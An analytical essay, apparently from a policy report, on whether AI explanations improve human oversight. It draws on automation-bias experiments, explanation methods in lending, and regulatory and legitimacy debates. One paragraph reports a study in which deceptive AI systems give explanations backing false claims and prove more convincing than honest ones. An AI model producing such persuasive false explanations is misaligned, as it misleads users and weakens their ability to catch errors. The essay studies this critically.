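Trust ratings can't show whether people are judging better or just deferring more. Gagan Bansal and colleagues could tell the difference in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) because they recorded whether people accepted right and wrong recommendations. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The similar accuracy mattered because in several earlier experiments the AI had been much better than the people it advised, so anything that made them defer to it would have improved their results, as in the invented example.

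With the accuracies matched, AI help still improved people's results, but explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. This is the clearest early evidence for the worry about explanations, although the participants were online workers with little at stake.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the AI models in the study were deliberately biased, including one that leaned heavily towards pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model. With a biased model, they could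 highlight areas irrelevant to the diagnosis.

| What clinicians saw | Change in diagnostic accuracy, from a baseline of 73% |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The biased models made clinicians much less accurate, and adding heat maps improved accuracy by only about two points, which was not statistically significant. Accuracy was slightly higher with explanations in both comparisons, so the experiment does not show that explanations make clinicians more gullible, though some people cite it as proof of that. It does count against the assumption that a trained professional who sees an explanation will notice that the model is broken. Most of these clinicians did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, so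 a doctor who had learned to look for bias might have done better.

### Israeli personnel and the replica targeting system

The largest recent study of explanations in weapons targeting found that participants accepted advice from AI too little, compared with advice from people. *Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross presented possible strikes through a close replica of a real decision-support system for targeting. According to the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the team wanted to know whether decision-makers would defer more to intelligence from AI than to intelligence from human analysts.

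*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Its abstract, reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), calls this strong evidence of algorithm aversion.

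According to the abstract, explanations reduced the aversion and led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the AI's recommendations. Shereshevsky goes a little further, writing that more detailed information eliminated the gap between AI and human sources. A reader commenting under Schneier's post describes the explanations as three points of source data, shown with each strike scenario in the second experiment. The commenter notes that approval was also higher among men, conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the enemy, all factors unrelated to the quality of the intelligence.

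The abstract and Shereshevsky's summary both report how willing participants were to approve strikes, but not how often they accepted wrong recommendations. Suppose that participants approved 60% of strikes recommended by AI and 70% of identical strikes recommended by officers, and that explanations raised the first figure to 70%. The extra approvals might all be of sound strikes, or all of mistaken ones. The finding of no automation bias is limited in a similar way. It means that participants did not favour the machine over the human analyst, but they might still have approved too many of the strikes each recommended.

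The result is good evidence on adoption, however. Explanations made military personnel readier to act on an AI's advice.

In *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, the British defence think tank RUSI attributes the reported 20-second checks on Lavender's targets to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure to approve many targets and tired analysts. An experiment with willing participants and no quota of targets can't reproduce the pressure or the fatigue. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. Either way, an officer's personal attitude to AI may matter less than orders and workload.

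Workload also affects how many strikes officers authorise. To illustrate how AI changes the scale of targeting, Shereshevsky compares a human process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with a system that produces 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. If officers approved 80% of the targets from the human process, they would authorise 80 strikes. If they distrusted AI so much that they approved only 20% of the system's targets, they would still authorise more than 3,600.

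### West Point cadets and wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues measured whether people accepted wrong recommendations. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries. The public sample came from the 9,000 adults in an experiment Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022, and included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

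Each participant decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and its tail. Participants did five practice rounds, then ten real ones with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, the participant gave an answer, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The experimenters described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still in testing. They made the advice right or wrong at random.

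Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice themselves. Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether right or wrong, the public switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 9.0% of rounds and the cadets in 3.9%. For rounds with wrong advice, their statistical model predicts that the public would follow it 18.2% of the time and cadets 8.3%.

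The cadets seem to have resisted bad advice better, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' military and AI training helped. The comparison can't establish that, because the cadets also did much better in the practice rounds (77% correct, against 52%) and the two surveys were three years apart, during which AI became far more familiar. The difference between the groups still remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores and knowledge of AI.

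Participants rejected correct AI advice at almost the same rate in both groups, 45.1% for the public and 44.4% for cadets. These rates probably overstate distrust of AI. Kahn and colleagues count people as following advice only if they switch to it, and judging by the number of rounds, the calculation appears to include every easier round with AI advice. If so, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, received matching AI advice and kept the same answer would count as rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of AI from confidence in one's first answer.

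The experiment gave participants no explanations, so it can't show whether explanations would have helped. It did test the effect of telling people how thoroughly an adviser had been tested. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as "extensively" tested and in 4.6% when testing was described as unfinished, while the public changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). The description had no connection with whether the advice was right, and cadets had no way to find that out. Paying attention to testing is sensible, but people who rely on documentation still have to trust whoever wrote it.

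### Explanations that make checking cheap

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. If reading an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, people will skip the explanation and either trust the machine or ignore it. In five studies, 731 participants worked through mazes with a simulated AI that suggested the exit. In hard mazes, explanations that highlighted the AI's route let participants check it without solving the maze, and they accepted fewer wrong answers. In easy mazes, where participants could readily find the exit themselves, explanations made little difference. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they stood to earn more for being right.

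This helps explain the failures. A clinician checking a heat map on an X-ray still has to read the X-ray, and a reader checking a language model's legal argument may have to find the cases. A maze is unusual because anyone can see whether a route works. Many real decisions offer no such easy check, though some do, as when a claim about a patient's allergy links to the entry in the patient's record.

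Experiments with language models broadly fit the same pattern. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked 308 people to answer factual questions with a model's help. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources, which they could check, or when its explanation visibly contradicted itself. Contradictions may become a less useful warning as models improve, since a more capable model can give a consistent explanation for a wrong answer.

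*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* (2024) examines a worse case, in which the system's explanation supports a false claim. People found these systems more convincing than honest ones, and the explanations could strengthen belief in misinformation.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (May 2026) used a placebo test to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of its presence. Participants judged how large a prediction model's error was. All of them saw the model's inputs, its performance figures and scores for how much each input had contributed. One group also read a language model's explanation of the prediction they were judging, and another read an explanation written for a different prediction.

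| What participants saw | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No written explanation | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Explanation of this prediction | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Explanation of a different prediction | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The differences in accuracy were well within what chance could produce. Confidence clearly rose with the matching explanation, but the evidence that it rose with the mismatched one was borderline. With only 600 answers, the test could have missed a moderate benefit. All participants also had the contribution scores already, so the test measured only what the prose added. The result is still a problem for using fluent explanations as a safety check, because participants did about as well when the explanation was for a different prediction.

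Reviews of many experiments have not found a general benefit either. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference. Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they too provide little evidence about current models. Kahn and colleagues cite a more recent review by Romeo and Conti (2025) to argue that the best protection against automation bias is a design that gets people to verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or demand too much effort can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

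Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Someone who has checked 200 recommendations and found nothing wrong has little reason to check the next one. If a system is right 99 times in 100, it may be reasonable to use it and even to encourage people to accept its advice. But the safety then comes from the system's accuracy, and the person reading the explanation contributes very little.

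### When a rule counts an explanation as a safeguard

Regulators who relax another check because users will see an explanation are assuming that the explanation will help users catch errors they would otherwise miss. The experiments don't support this in general. Some explanations do help with some tasks, mainly where checking the explanation is much easier than redoing the work, but others that look just as good don't. A regulator can't easily tell which kind an explanation is by reading it, because the difference depends on how the intended users behave when the system is wrong.

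Before selling a system, developers could measure how explanations change what users accept. They would give the intended users a mix of right and wrong recommendations, show explanations to half of the users, and record how often each group accepts the right recommendations and the wrong ones. The errors should be ones the system actually makes, since absurd planted errors are too easy to spot. Users should also have as much time as they would at work.

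The trial can be small if the effect is large. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in accepted errors from 40% to 80%, as in the invented example, a developer would need users to judge only about 20 wrong recommendations in each group. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% would take about 1,100 in each, assuming the judgements are independent. A small trial that found no rise therefore wouldn't establish that the explanation is harmless.

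If explanations lead users to accept more correct recommendations and just as many wrong ones as before, they are useful and the developer should probably include them. But they don't reduce the number of errors that get through, so they give a regulator no reason to drop another check. An exemption based on user review needs evidence that explanations lead users to reject more wrong recommendations, and enough of them to make up for the check the exemption removes.

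## How the regulated party chooses its explanation

A company that has to explain its system decides what the explanation contains, and it usually has several true explanations to choose from. Researchers make this decision in experiments on how people use explanations.

### One refusal and three true explanations

Suppose a lender scores applicants by a simple formula, with income and savings in thousands of dollars:

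score = income + 2 × savings − 10 if the applicant lives in a flagged postcode

The pass mark is 55. One applicant has an income of 40, savings of 8 and a flagged postcode. She scores 40 + 16 − 10 = 46, and the lender refuses her. Any one of three changes would have won approval:

| Change | New score |
|---|---|
| Income rises by 9 | 49 + 16 − 10 = 55 |
| Savings rise by 4.5 | 40 + 25 − 10 = 55 |
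| The postcode is not flagged | 40 + 16 = 56 |

A lender with a legal duty to give reasons could tell a rejected applicant that an extra $9,000 of income would have been enough. This is true and may be useful to her, but it leaves out that the lender would have approved the same application from another postcode. If most people in the postcodes that count against applicants belong to one ethnic group, she would need that fact to challenge the decision. Doshi-Velez and colleagues proposed checking an explanation against the system's behaviour as inputs change, but this would expose the omission only if the checker thought to change the postcode.

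Statements like these are counterfactual explanations, which name a change to the inputs that would have changed the result. The other common method is feature attribution, which divides responsibility for the result among the inputs. Attribution also has more than one correct answer, because the shares depend on whom the applicant is compared with. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 50 and savings of 10, and one applicant in five lives in a flagged postcode. In the refused applicant's own postcode, the average income is 46 and the average savings are 9.

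| Compared with | Income | Savings | Postcode | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average applicant | −10 | −4 | −8 | −22 |
| The average applicant from her postcode | −6 | −2 | 0 | −8 |

Both comparisons are arithmetically correct, but if the lender reports the two largest factors, the first gives income and postcode and the second gives income and savings.

This lender's formula has three inputs, and anyone who saw it would notice the postcode penalty. Real models often have dozens of inputs and no readable formula. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) used a standard set of German credit records that describes each person by 20 features. With a common type of opaque model, it found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person.

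### How far the methods disagree

A company that uses feature attribution must first pick a method, and the methods often give different answers. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) compared six of them on models trained on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted reoffending, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. But two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, agreed closely on photographs when both worked with large patches of the image.

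Some disagreement between explanation methods is legitimate because they measure different properties of a model. But people who rely on these methods seem to have no good way to choose between them. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had run into conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. In a separate exercise, 86% of responses came from practitioners who either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know how to resolve the conflict.

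Even a single method can give different explanations for the same decision. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes two SHAP runs on the same model and the same refused loan applicant. The first run gave the top three factors as the credit amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. The second replaced all three with savings, the state of the applicant's current account and credit history. The model was highly confident in the refusal both times.

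The cause is mostly computational. An exact SHAP calculation has to try each feature with every combination of the others, which for 16 features means 32,768 combinations per feature. The software therefore uses a sample of the combinations, and different samples can change the ranking. Larger samples make the ranking more stable but take more computation. An honest lender who runs the software once may report factors that a second run would have dropped.

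The lender also chooses the model. Bordt and colleagues trained two types of model on diabetes data and found that the models agreed on 94% of predictions but could explain the same prediction differently. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares explanations only where the models' predictions agree and attributes the remaining differences to the type of model. A regulator could hardly object to either of two equally accurate models, even if only one produces explanations that mention postcodes.

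### Explanations that barely depend on the model

Some methods have a more basic fault. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) studied methods that draw heat maps for image models, like the ones clinicians saw in the chest X-ray experiment. In one test, they replaced the model's learned weights with random numbers. In another, they trained a model on images with shuffled labels. A heat map that explains what a model has learned should change a great deal in both tests.

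Two methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, produced nearly the same maps after the model's learned weights were removed. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. The maps looked sensible because they outlined the bird in the photograph, and a reviewer judging by eye could have approved them. Two other methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed the test.

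Later work has disputed the details. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) redesigned the tasks and found that guided backpropagation passed, though it accepted the principle that an explanation should depend on the model. Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier and reports that the maps change substantially when the weights are random.

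A test of whether an explanation depends on the model shows only that the two are related. A regulator who accepts explanations should require at least that much, but many methods pass, so a company can still choose the one whose results it prefers.

### When the two sides want different things

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. When engineers look for faults in their own model, the setting is cooperative. Everyone wants the most informative explanation, and having several helps. The setting is adversarial when the provider of the explanation is, for example, a bank facing an applicant who may sue, and it wants an explanation that nobody can contest. They argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for its decision, so an examiner can't show that the bank gave the wrong one.

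An examiner could at least check that the explanation is consistent with the model, but only if she can submit test cases to the model. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner with that access should ignore the explanation and test the model herself. This goes a little too far, since a developer's explanation may suggest what to test first. But it is good advice in the postcode case, because the lender's statement about income would draw her attention away from the postcode.

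The argument rests on incentives and simulations, so it does not show how often lenders select explanations to protect themselves. Many may not, particularly if they deal with the same customers or regulators for years and would lose their trust if caught. Bordt and colleagues accept that long relationships give a provider a reason to be truthful. They also classify medical diagnosis as partly cooperative, because the developer and the doctor both want the right answer. But the developer may also want its explanation to satisfy the FDA's exemption, which gives even a largely cooperative developer a reason to be selective.

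Researchers have also shown that a provider can deliberately build explanations that make a biased model look fair. Selection among true explanations may be harder to police, because each one would pass a check for accuracy. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as cherry-picked if another ranks higher by the provider's own criterion. A lender that prefers to change as few inputs as possible can therefore give any of the three explanations in the loan example without cherry-picking, since each changes only one input. A lender that prefers the smallest change must first decide how many dollars of income are equivalent to a different postcode.

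Hinns and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could detect cherry-picking. Ordinary variation between runs often affected the usual quality scores more than cherry-picking did. An auditor with the full code could confirm that the stated procedure produces the reported explanation, but could not rule out that the provider had tried others and withheld them.

### Why a firm might prefer an opaque system

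A company can also choose how explainable to make the system in the first place. Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, model this as a game between a firm and a regulator. The firm's algorithm may do something harmful, which they call misconduct. The firm chooses its level of explainability, x, and how much effort to put into compliance, which determines the probability p that there is no misconduct. The regulator chooses m, the probability of an audit. If an audit finds misconduct, the firm pays a fine F. The firm tries to minimise

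C(x) + Ψ(x, p) + (1 − p) × m × η(x) × F

C(x) is the cost of moving away from the technology's natural level of explainability, and Ψ(x, p) is the cost of compliance. The last term is the expected fine, in which η(x) is the probability that an audit detects misconduct if it has occurred. Explainability makes compliance cheaper by helping the firm find its own faults, but it may also help the auditor find them.

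Suppose a firm has a 10% chance of misconduct and a 50% chance of being audited, and the fine for detected misconduct is $10 million. A more explainable system raises the chance that an audit detects misconduct from 20% to 60%, which raises the expected fine from $100,000 to $300,000. If the system also saves $500,000 in compliance costs, the firm will probably invest in it. If it saves only $50,000, the firm is better off with an opaque system. In the full model, the firm and the regulator also adjust the probabilities of misconduct and audit in response to each other, but the outcome still depends on how much explainability increases detection and how much it saves the firm. When it helps the auditor a lot and the firm only a little, the firm pays to make its system less explainable than it would have been without any audits.

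The results change if the regulator can see how explainable each system is before deciding whom to audit. An explainable system then signals that its owner has probably complied, so the regulator audits it less, and firms invest more in explainability. But the regulator may be tempted to audit explainable systems more, because those audits are more likely to find something. Lambin and Raizonville call this regulatory opportunism. It can outweigh the first effect when fines are small and explainability helps audits much more than it helps compliance. Disclosure then leads to less explainability and less compliance.

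In the worst case, the regulator cannot detect misconduct if the technology is left in its natural state. The firm then spends nothing on explainability or compliance, and the regulator has no reason to audit. Lambin and Raizonville suggest a minimum explainability standard for this case, though they admit that a regulator would first have to define and measure explainability. They also expect firms to invest much more if required to prove their innocence, but do not model this.

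The model leaves out the firm's choice of explanation. In it, an audit's chance of detecting misconduct depends on how explainable the system is, but not on what the firm tells the auditor. The lender in the loan example can understand its postcode penalty and still tell the regulator only about income, which may make the penalty harder to find.

*Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) models two competing firms that choose explanations, quality and price, and consumers who differ in how much they value quality and explanation. A policymaker either sets a level of explanation, which can be mandatory or optional, or leaves the market unregulated. In this model, mandating some explanation often makes society better off, but requiring full explanation can leave both firms and consumers worse off. Optional rules can do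 as well as mandatory ones, partly because firms that offer different explanations can avoid price wars and serve consumers with different preferences.

The harm in the title is economic and concerns prices and products. The model has no unsafe systems for an explanation to reveal or conceal, and it assumes that explanations cost nothing to produce. It therefore offers little evidence on whether a mandate would keep dangerous products off the market, which is closer to the question Lambin and Raizonville address. However, one result bears on the choice of explanation. Unregulated firms may do best by offering the same amount of explanation through different methods, so a customer refused by two lenders could get reasons that are hard to compare.

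### What a team produced when told to comply

In *Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, presented at a 2024 conference on fairness and accountability, Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues describe a ten-week experiment at two American universities to write a rule that would be harder to evade. One student drafted an explainability policy each week for seven weeks. Another student, with a background in computer science, then tried to comply with it for systems such as a loan-default predictor. She often also built a deliberately bad model or explanation and argued that it met the policy.

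The first drafts of the requirement were easy to satisfy and achieved little. One required a plain-language statement of the tool's "general functional nature", and the engineering side could think of little to say except that the system used AI and what the model was called. Tighter wording did not always help. A later draft limited explanations to "3 lines of 12-point serif type" to stop companies from overwhelming readers with text, but the policy side dropped the limit after explanations got worse because the useful information no longer fitted.

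In one adversarial attempt, the student trained a biased model to predict sepsis and explained that the model weighed age heavily for patients over 50 and hardly at all for younger ones. The policy team sensed a problem and asked questions that helped to reveal the bias. Nahar and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that regulators may recognise bad explanations even without agreeing on what a good one is. But the conditions were favourable, because the reviewers met the student every week, could question her freely and knew that she sometimes cheated on purpose. The experiment also involved only one team and didn't count how many bad explanations got through, so it can't show whether such a policy would reliably stop them.

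The team's most useful discovery, in the sixth week, was that no technical output could prove that users understood an explanation, and that evidence of this would require studies with people. Even so, the final draft specified the audience, the purpose and the situations in which the tool would be dangerous, but did not require proof that the explanations worked.

### Taking the choice away

The simplest remedy is an adequacy standard that defines in advance what counts as a sufficient explanation. A regulator could require lenders to report every change to a single input that would have reversed the decision, which would reveal that the postcode mattered. A list of 100 or more counterfactuals would be useless to an applicant, so the regulator would also have to name inputs that must be reported whenever changing them could have reversed the decision. Hinns and colleagues recommend that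 each industry agree on the method, the ranking criterion and the random settings, so that providers can't adjust them after seeing the results.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a technical version of the same idea. Its method fixes the concepts and the baseline for comparison before training, so every resulting model is explained in the same terms. The developer still has some discretion if it chooses the concepts. For a model as simple as the lender's, publishing the formula would be enough. In 2022, Bordt and colleagues expected inherently interpretable models to be harder to manipulate but knew of no research testing this where the parties' interests conflict.

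An examiner can learn more from access to the model than from explanations, whatever standard they meet. She could take every refused applicant from a flagged postcode, remove the flag and run the formula again. If 150 of 400 then passed, she would know that those 150 refusals depended on the postcode. She could not learn that number from an explanation of any single decision. Companies have strong reasons to resist such access because it may expose trade secrets. *Habemus a Right to an Explanation*, Nannini's 2024 review of the EU debate, describes a compromise in which individuals receive a meaningful summary while regulators and expert auditors see much more. It also warns that regulators may lack the expertise to use what they see.

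If an authority still wants explanations of individual decisions, the auditor can choose them. The company would commit to a model and let the auditor submit test cases. The auditor would then pick the applicants, the explanation method and the comparison group. The company would still choose the model, but it could no longer decide whether an explanation mentions the postcode.

The auditor also needs to examine enough cases. In one test by Hinns and colleagues, the first ten cases looked consistent with the provider's stated procedure, but a check of 100 found eight that were not. At that rate, an auditor who sampled ten cases at random would miss the problem about 43% of the time, and would need to sample 36 to reduce that to 5%.

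## Explanation as a source of authority and a way to shift blame

People may accept an organisation's decisions more readily when it explains them, even if the explanations don't help anyone judge or contest those decisions. Critics of explanation rules call this legitimation, which means getting people to accept a use of power as rightful, whether or not it is. This affects deployment because public opposition can keep a system out of use. A city that expects protests over an automated benefits system may abandon it, or may buy a version that prints reasons and face fewer protests.

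The critique rests on four premises:

1. Explanations make people readier to accept a decision-maker's authority.
2. Explanations to the people affected do little to improve the decisions or to help anyone overturn them.
3. The organisation that sells or uses the system largely controls what the explanations contain.
4. People who accept a system press less for stronger checks, such as independent testing or a ban.

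If all four premises hold, a duty to explain can bring flawed systems into use sooner and keep them in use longer. The last premise, which connects acceptance to deployment, has the least evidence.

### Four functions of giving reasons

*The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) identifies four functions of the reasons that law requires judges and officials to give: they improve the decision, help people challenge it, respect the human agency of both sides, and strengthen the decision-maker's authority. The paper concludes that when software makes the decision and an explanation method supplies the reasons, those reasons serve only the last function.

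Judges who must write reasons may slow down, notice a gap in their argument and worry that an appeal court will find it. This pressure doesn't affect a trained model, and explaining the model's output afterwards doesn't change the output. But it can affect the company that trains and deploys the model. A lender that knows it will have to tell applicants their postcode counted against them may remove postcodes from its model. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues mention possible effects on designers and deployers, but suppose that these are small and leave them to later research. That assumption is the weakest part of their case, because regulators address explanation requirements to companies, which do respond to pressure.

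They give two reasons to doubt that explanations help people challenge decisions. First, common methods produce something like a bar chart of feature scores, which may give an engineer a clue but means little to a layperson. Second, providers have an incentive to be vague or misleading, as the example of the refused loan applicant with three true explanations shows. The objection to charts is weaker because it depends on how the explanation is presented. An applicant who learns that the lender recorded her income as $4,000 instead of $40,000 doesn't need an expert to correct the error.

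Giving reasons respects human agency by treating the recipient as someone who can weigh them. It also expresses the decision-maker's moral responsibility, which software lacks. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues doubt that a machine's explanation can respect the person who receives it, but they place that question outside the scope of their paper. Their conclusion that explanations fail to respect human agency is therefore closer to a suspicion than a finding.

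They argue that software explanations are very good at strengthening authority. They cite tests in which GPT-4 gave coherent explanations for wrong answers, the food-recommendation experiment on placebo explanations, and a 2017 survey of several hundred papers in which researchers' aims had shifted from transparency towards trust and persuasion. But they use "authority" to include being accountable and setting a guide for later cases, and they say a model's explanations do neither. Their evidence therefore shows at most that explanations increase acceptance, and only indirectly, because experiments on trust usually measure whether people believe or follow a recommendation. A bank's customer can believe its explanation and still think the bank should not have used her browsing history.

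### Visible compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman described how organizations can gain legitimacy from having compliance structures, even if no one finds a particular explanation persuasive. American civil-rights laws of the 1960s banned discrimination at work without specifying how employers had to comply. Employers responded by creating visible structures, such as equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Some of these changed how employers treated their staff. Others were symbolic compliance, which looks like obedience to the law but changes little. Over time, judges began to treat the existence of these structures as evidence of fair treatment.

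Edelman has better evidence than most writers on legitimation. In 2011 Edelman and four colleagues published an analysis of 1,024 federal civil-rights opinions and found that judges had shown this deference more often over the decades. Judges deferred most when plaintiffs had little power or when the ruling concerned something judges couldn't observe. A neural network's reasoning is very hard to observe, so judges might defer to explanation tools in the same way. However, this extrapolates from employment law, where the judges were ruling on employers' conduct, not on products.

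The legal scholar Ari Waldman applied Edelman's account to privacy in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). He interviewed people who work on privacy compliance and argued that companies produce impact assessments, policies and audit trails that come to stand in for privacy. Interviews are good evidence of how insiders think about compliance, but they can't show how much privacy customers lost as a result.

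Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) explains why an inspector might settle for paperwork. Auditors often can't examine an activity directly, so they examine the organisation's system for controlling it. An auditor might confirm that a hospital has a procedure for investigating infections but not look at its infection rate. Similarly, a regulator could confirm that a lender has an explanation tool, trained staff and tidy records, but never check an explanation against the model. Power interprets mostly British practice and doesn't count how often audits miss serious faults.

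On Edelman's account, the AI Act's vague transparency duty and its reliance on self-assessment would be warning signs. But the high-risk rules haven't taken effect yet, so this is only a prediction. Lawyers could test it later by checking whether courts ask for evidence that a company's explanations match its model, or accept the existence of an explanation tool as enough.

### Explanation in place of disclosure

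Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned in a 2017 article, *Slave to the Algorithm?*, that a right to explanation could create a "transparency fallacy". Most people lack the time or expertise to use an explanation, so the right may reassure them more than it protects them. Edwards and Veale preferred tools that don't rely on individuals, including impact assessments and certification. Waldman's interviews suggest that companies can also reduce these tools to paperwork.

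In *Seeing without Knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford list ten limits of transparency. Two bear directly on deployment: disclosure achieves little if nobody has the power to act on it, and an organisation can hide what matters in a mass of detail. They argue both points conceptually, with illustrations, and don't measure how often either happens.

Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, distinguish disclosure, which gives outsiders the documents, data or code, from communication, in which the organisation chooses how to describe what it keeps hidden. Post-hoc explanations are a form of communication. One example in the paper is the European Central Bank, which resisted releasing raw information about its deliberations and argued that transparency meant explaining its policy clearly. Busuioc et al. fear that AI companies will similarly treat an explanation as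 a reason to keep the model secret.

Busuioc and colleagues argue that full disclosure would be useful even though most citizens can't read source code, because journalists, academics and campaign groups can, and they often find the faults. When models are secret, these investigators have to reconstruct them from the outside and can only guess at the cause of a disparity.

They also describe the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities used a learning algorithm that disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Wrongly accused families went bankrupt, and the state took thousands of children into foster care. Parents who challenged the system learned that officials couldn't see the algorithm's inputs. The case is a strong argument for giving outsiders access, but weaker evidence against explanations, since the families received hardly any.

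The claim that providers control the explanations is based on the text of the draft AI Act, so others can check it. The final version of 2024 is somewhat better. It added a right to complain to the authorities, a duty on public bodies to assess the effects of high-risk systems on fundamental rights, and the right to an explanation in Article 86. But providers still choose most of what they reveal. The further claim that explanation makes secrecy respectable is an interpretation, though a plausible one.

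None of these works measures whether explanation requirements lead organisations to adopt systems they would otherwise have rejected. A study could compare similar agencies with and without such a requirement and count the systems each one bought.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), safeguards with little evidence behind them helped keep a disputed system in use, though they were warnings and human review rather than explanations of the system's scores. The case concerned COMPAS, a commercial program with a secret formula that scores defendants on how likely they are to be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use the scores in sentencing if they kept their discretion and if a written list of concerns about the program accompanied each score. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that the court was worried about accuracy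 and due process, and that a judge's discretion fixes neither. The court also upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score that changes nothing has no use.

### Why governments owe explanations anyway

Even if explanations mostly win acceptance, there is good reason to think citizens lose something when a government stops giving them. Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that people who govern others have to show that their decisions are justified, that they followed proper procedures, and that they had the right to decide at all. Citizens can't check any of this if the powerful work in secret.

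In one of Lazar's examples, a town uses a computer to pick 100 residents at random as litter constables. The town tells only those residents and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders someone to pick up a wrapper, and nobody can tell whether the stranger is a constable or a bully. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give its constables any authority, however sincerely it meant to.

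On this view, officials owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only partly to each person affected. They must be able to show a reasonably competent citizen what rules they applied, what data they used, whether they treated like cases alike and who was responsible. Much of this is documentation, and Lazar doesn't think it requires a detailed account of how a neural network works.

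Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why such information matters. Its automated system sent people notices demanding that they repay benefits, based partly on averaging their annual income over the year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months and claimed unemployment benefit in the other six, when they earned nothing. Averaging gives them an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 without earnings, so benefits they were entitled to look like an overpayment. The scheme had no lawful basis for raising debts this way. Anyone who saw the rule could spot the flaw without technical training, and it affected every case with uneven earnings. But the rule received full legal scrutiny only after people sued the government, years after the notices began.

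Lazar and the critics partly mean different things by authority. For Wasserman Rozen and colleagues, reasons strengthen authority by making decisions easier to accept. For Lazar, authority is the right to exercise power, and legitimacy means keeping power within its proper limits. Many Australians paid their Robodebt notices, so the scheme had considerable acceptance even though it had no right to their money. An early explanation of the averaging rule would have reduced that acceptance, which Lazar would count as a success.

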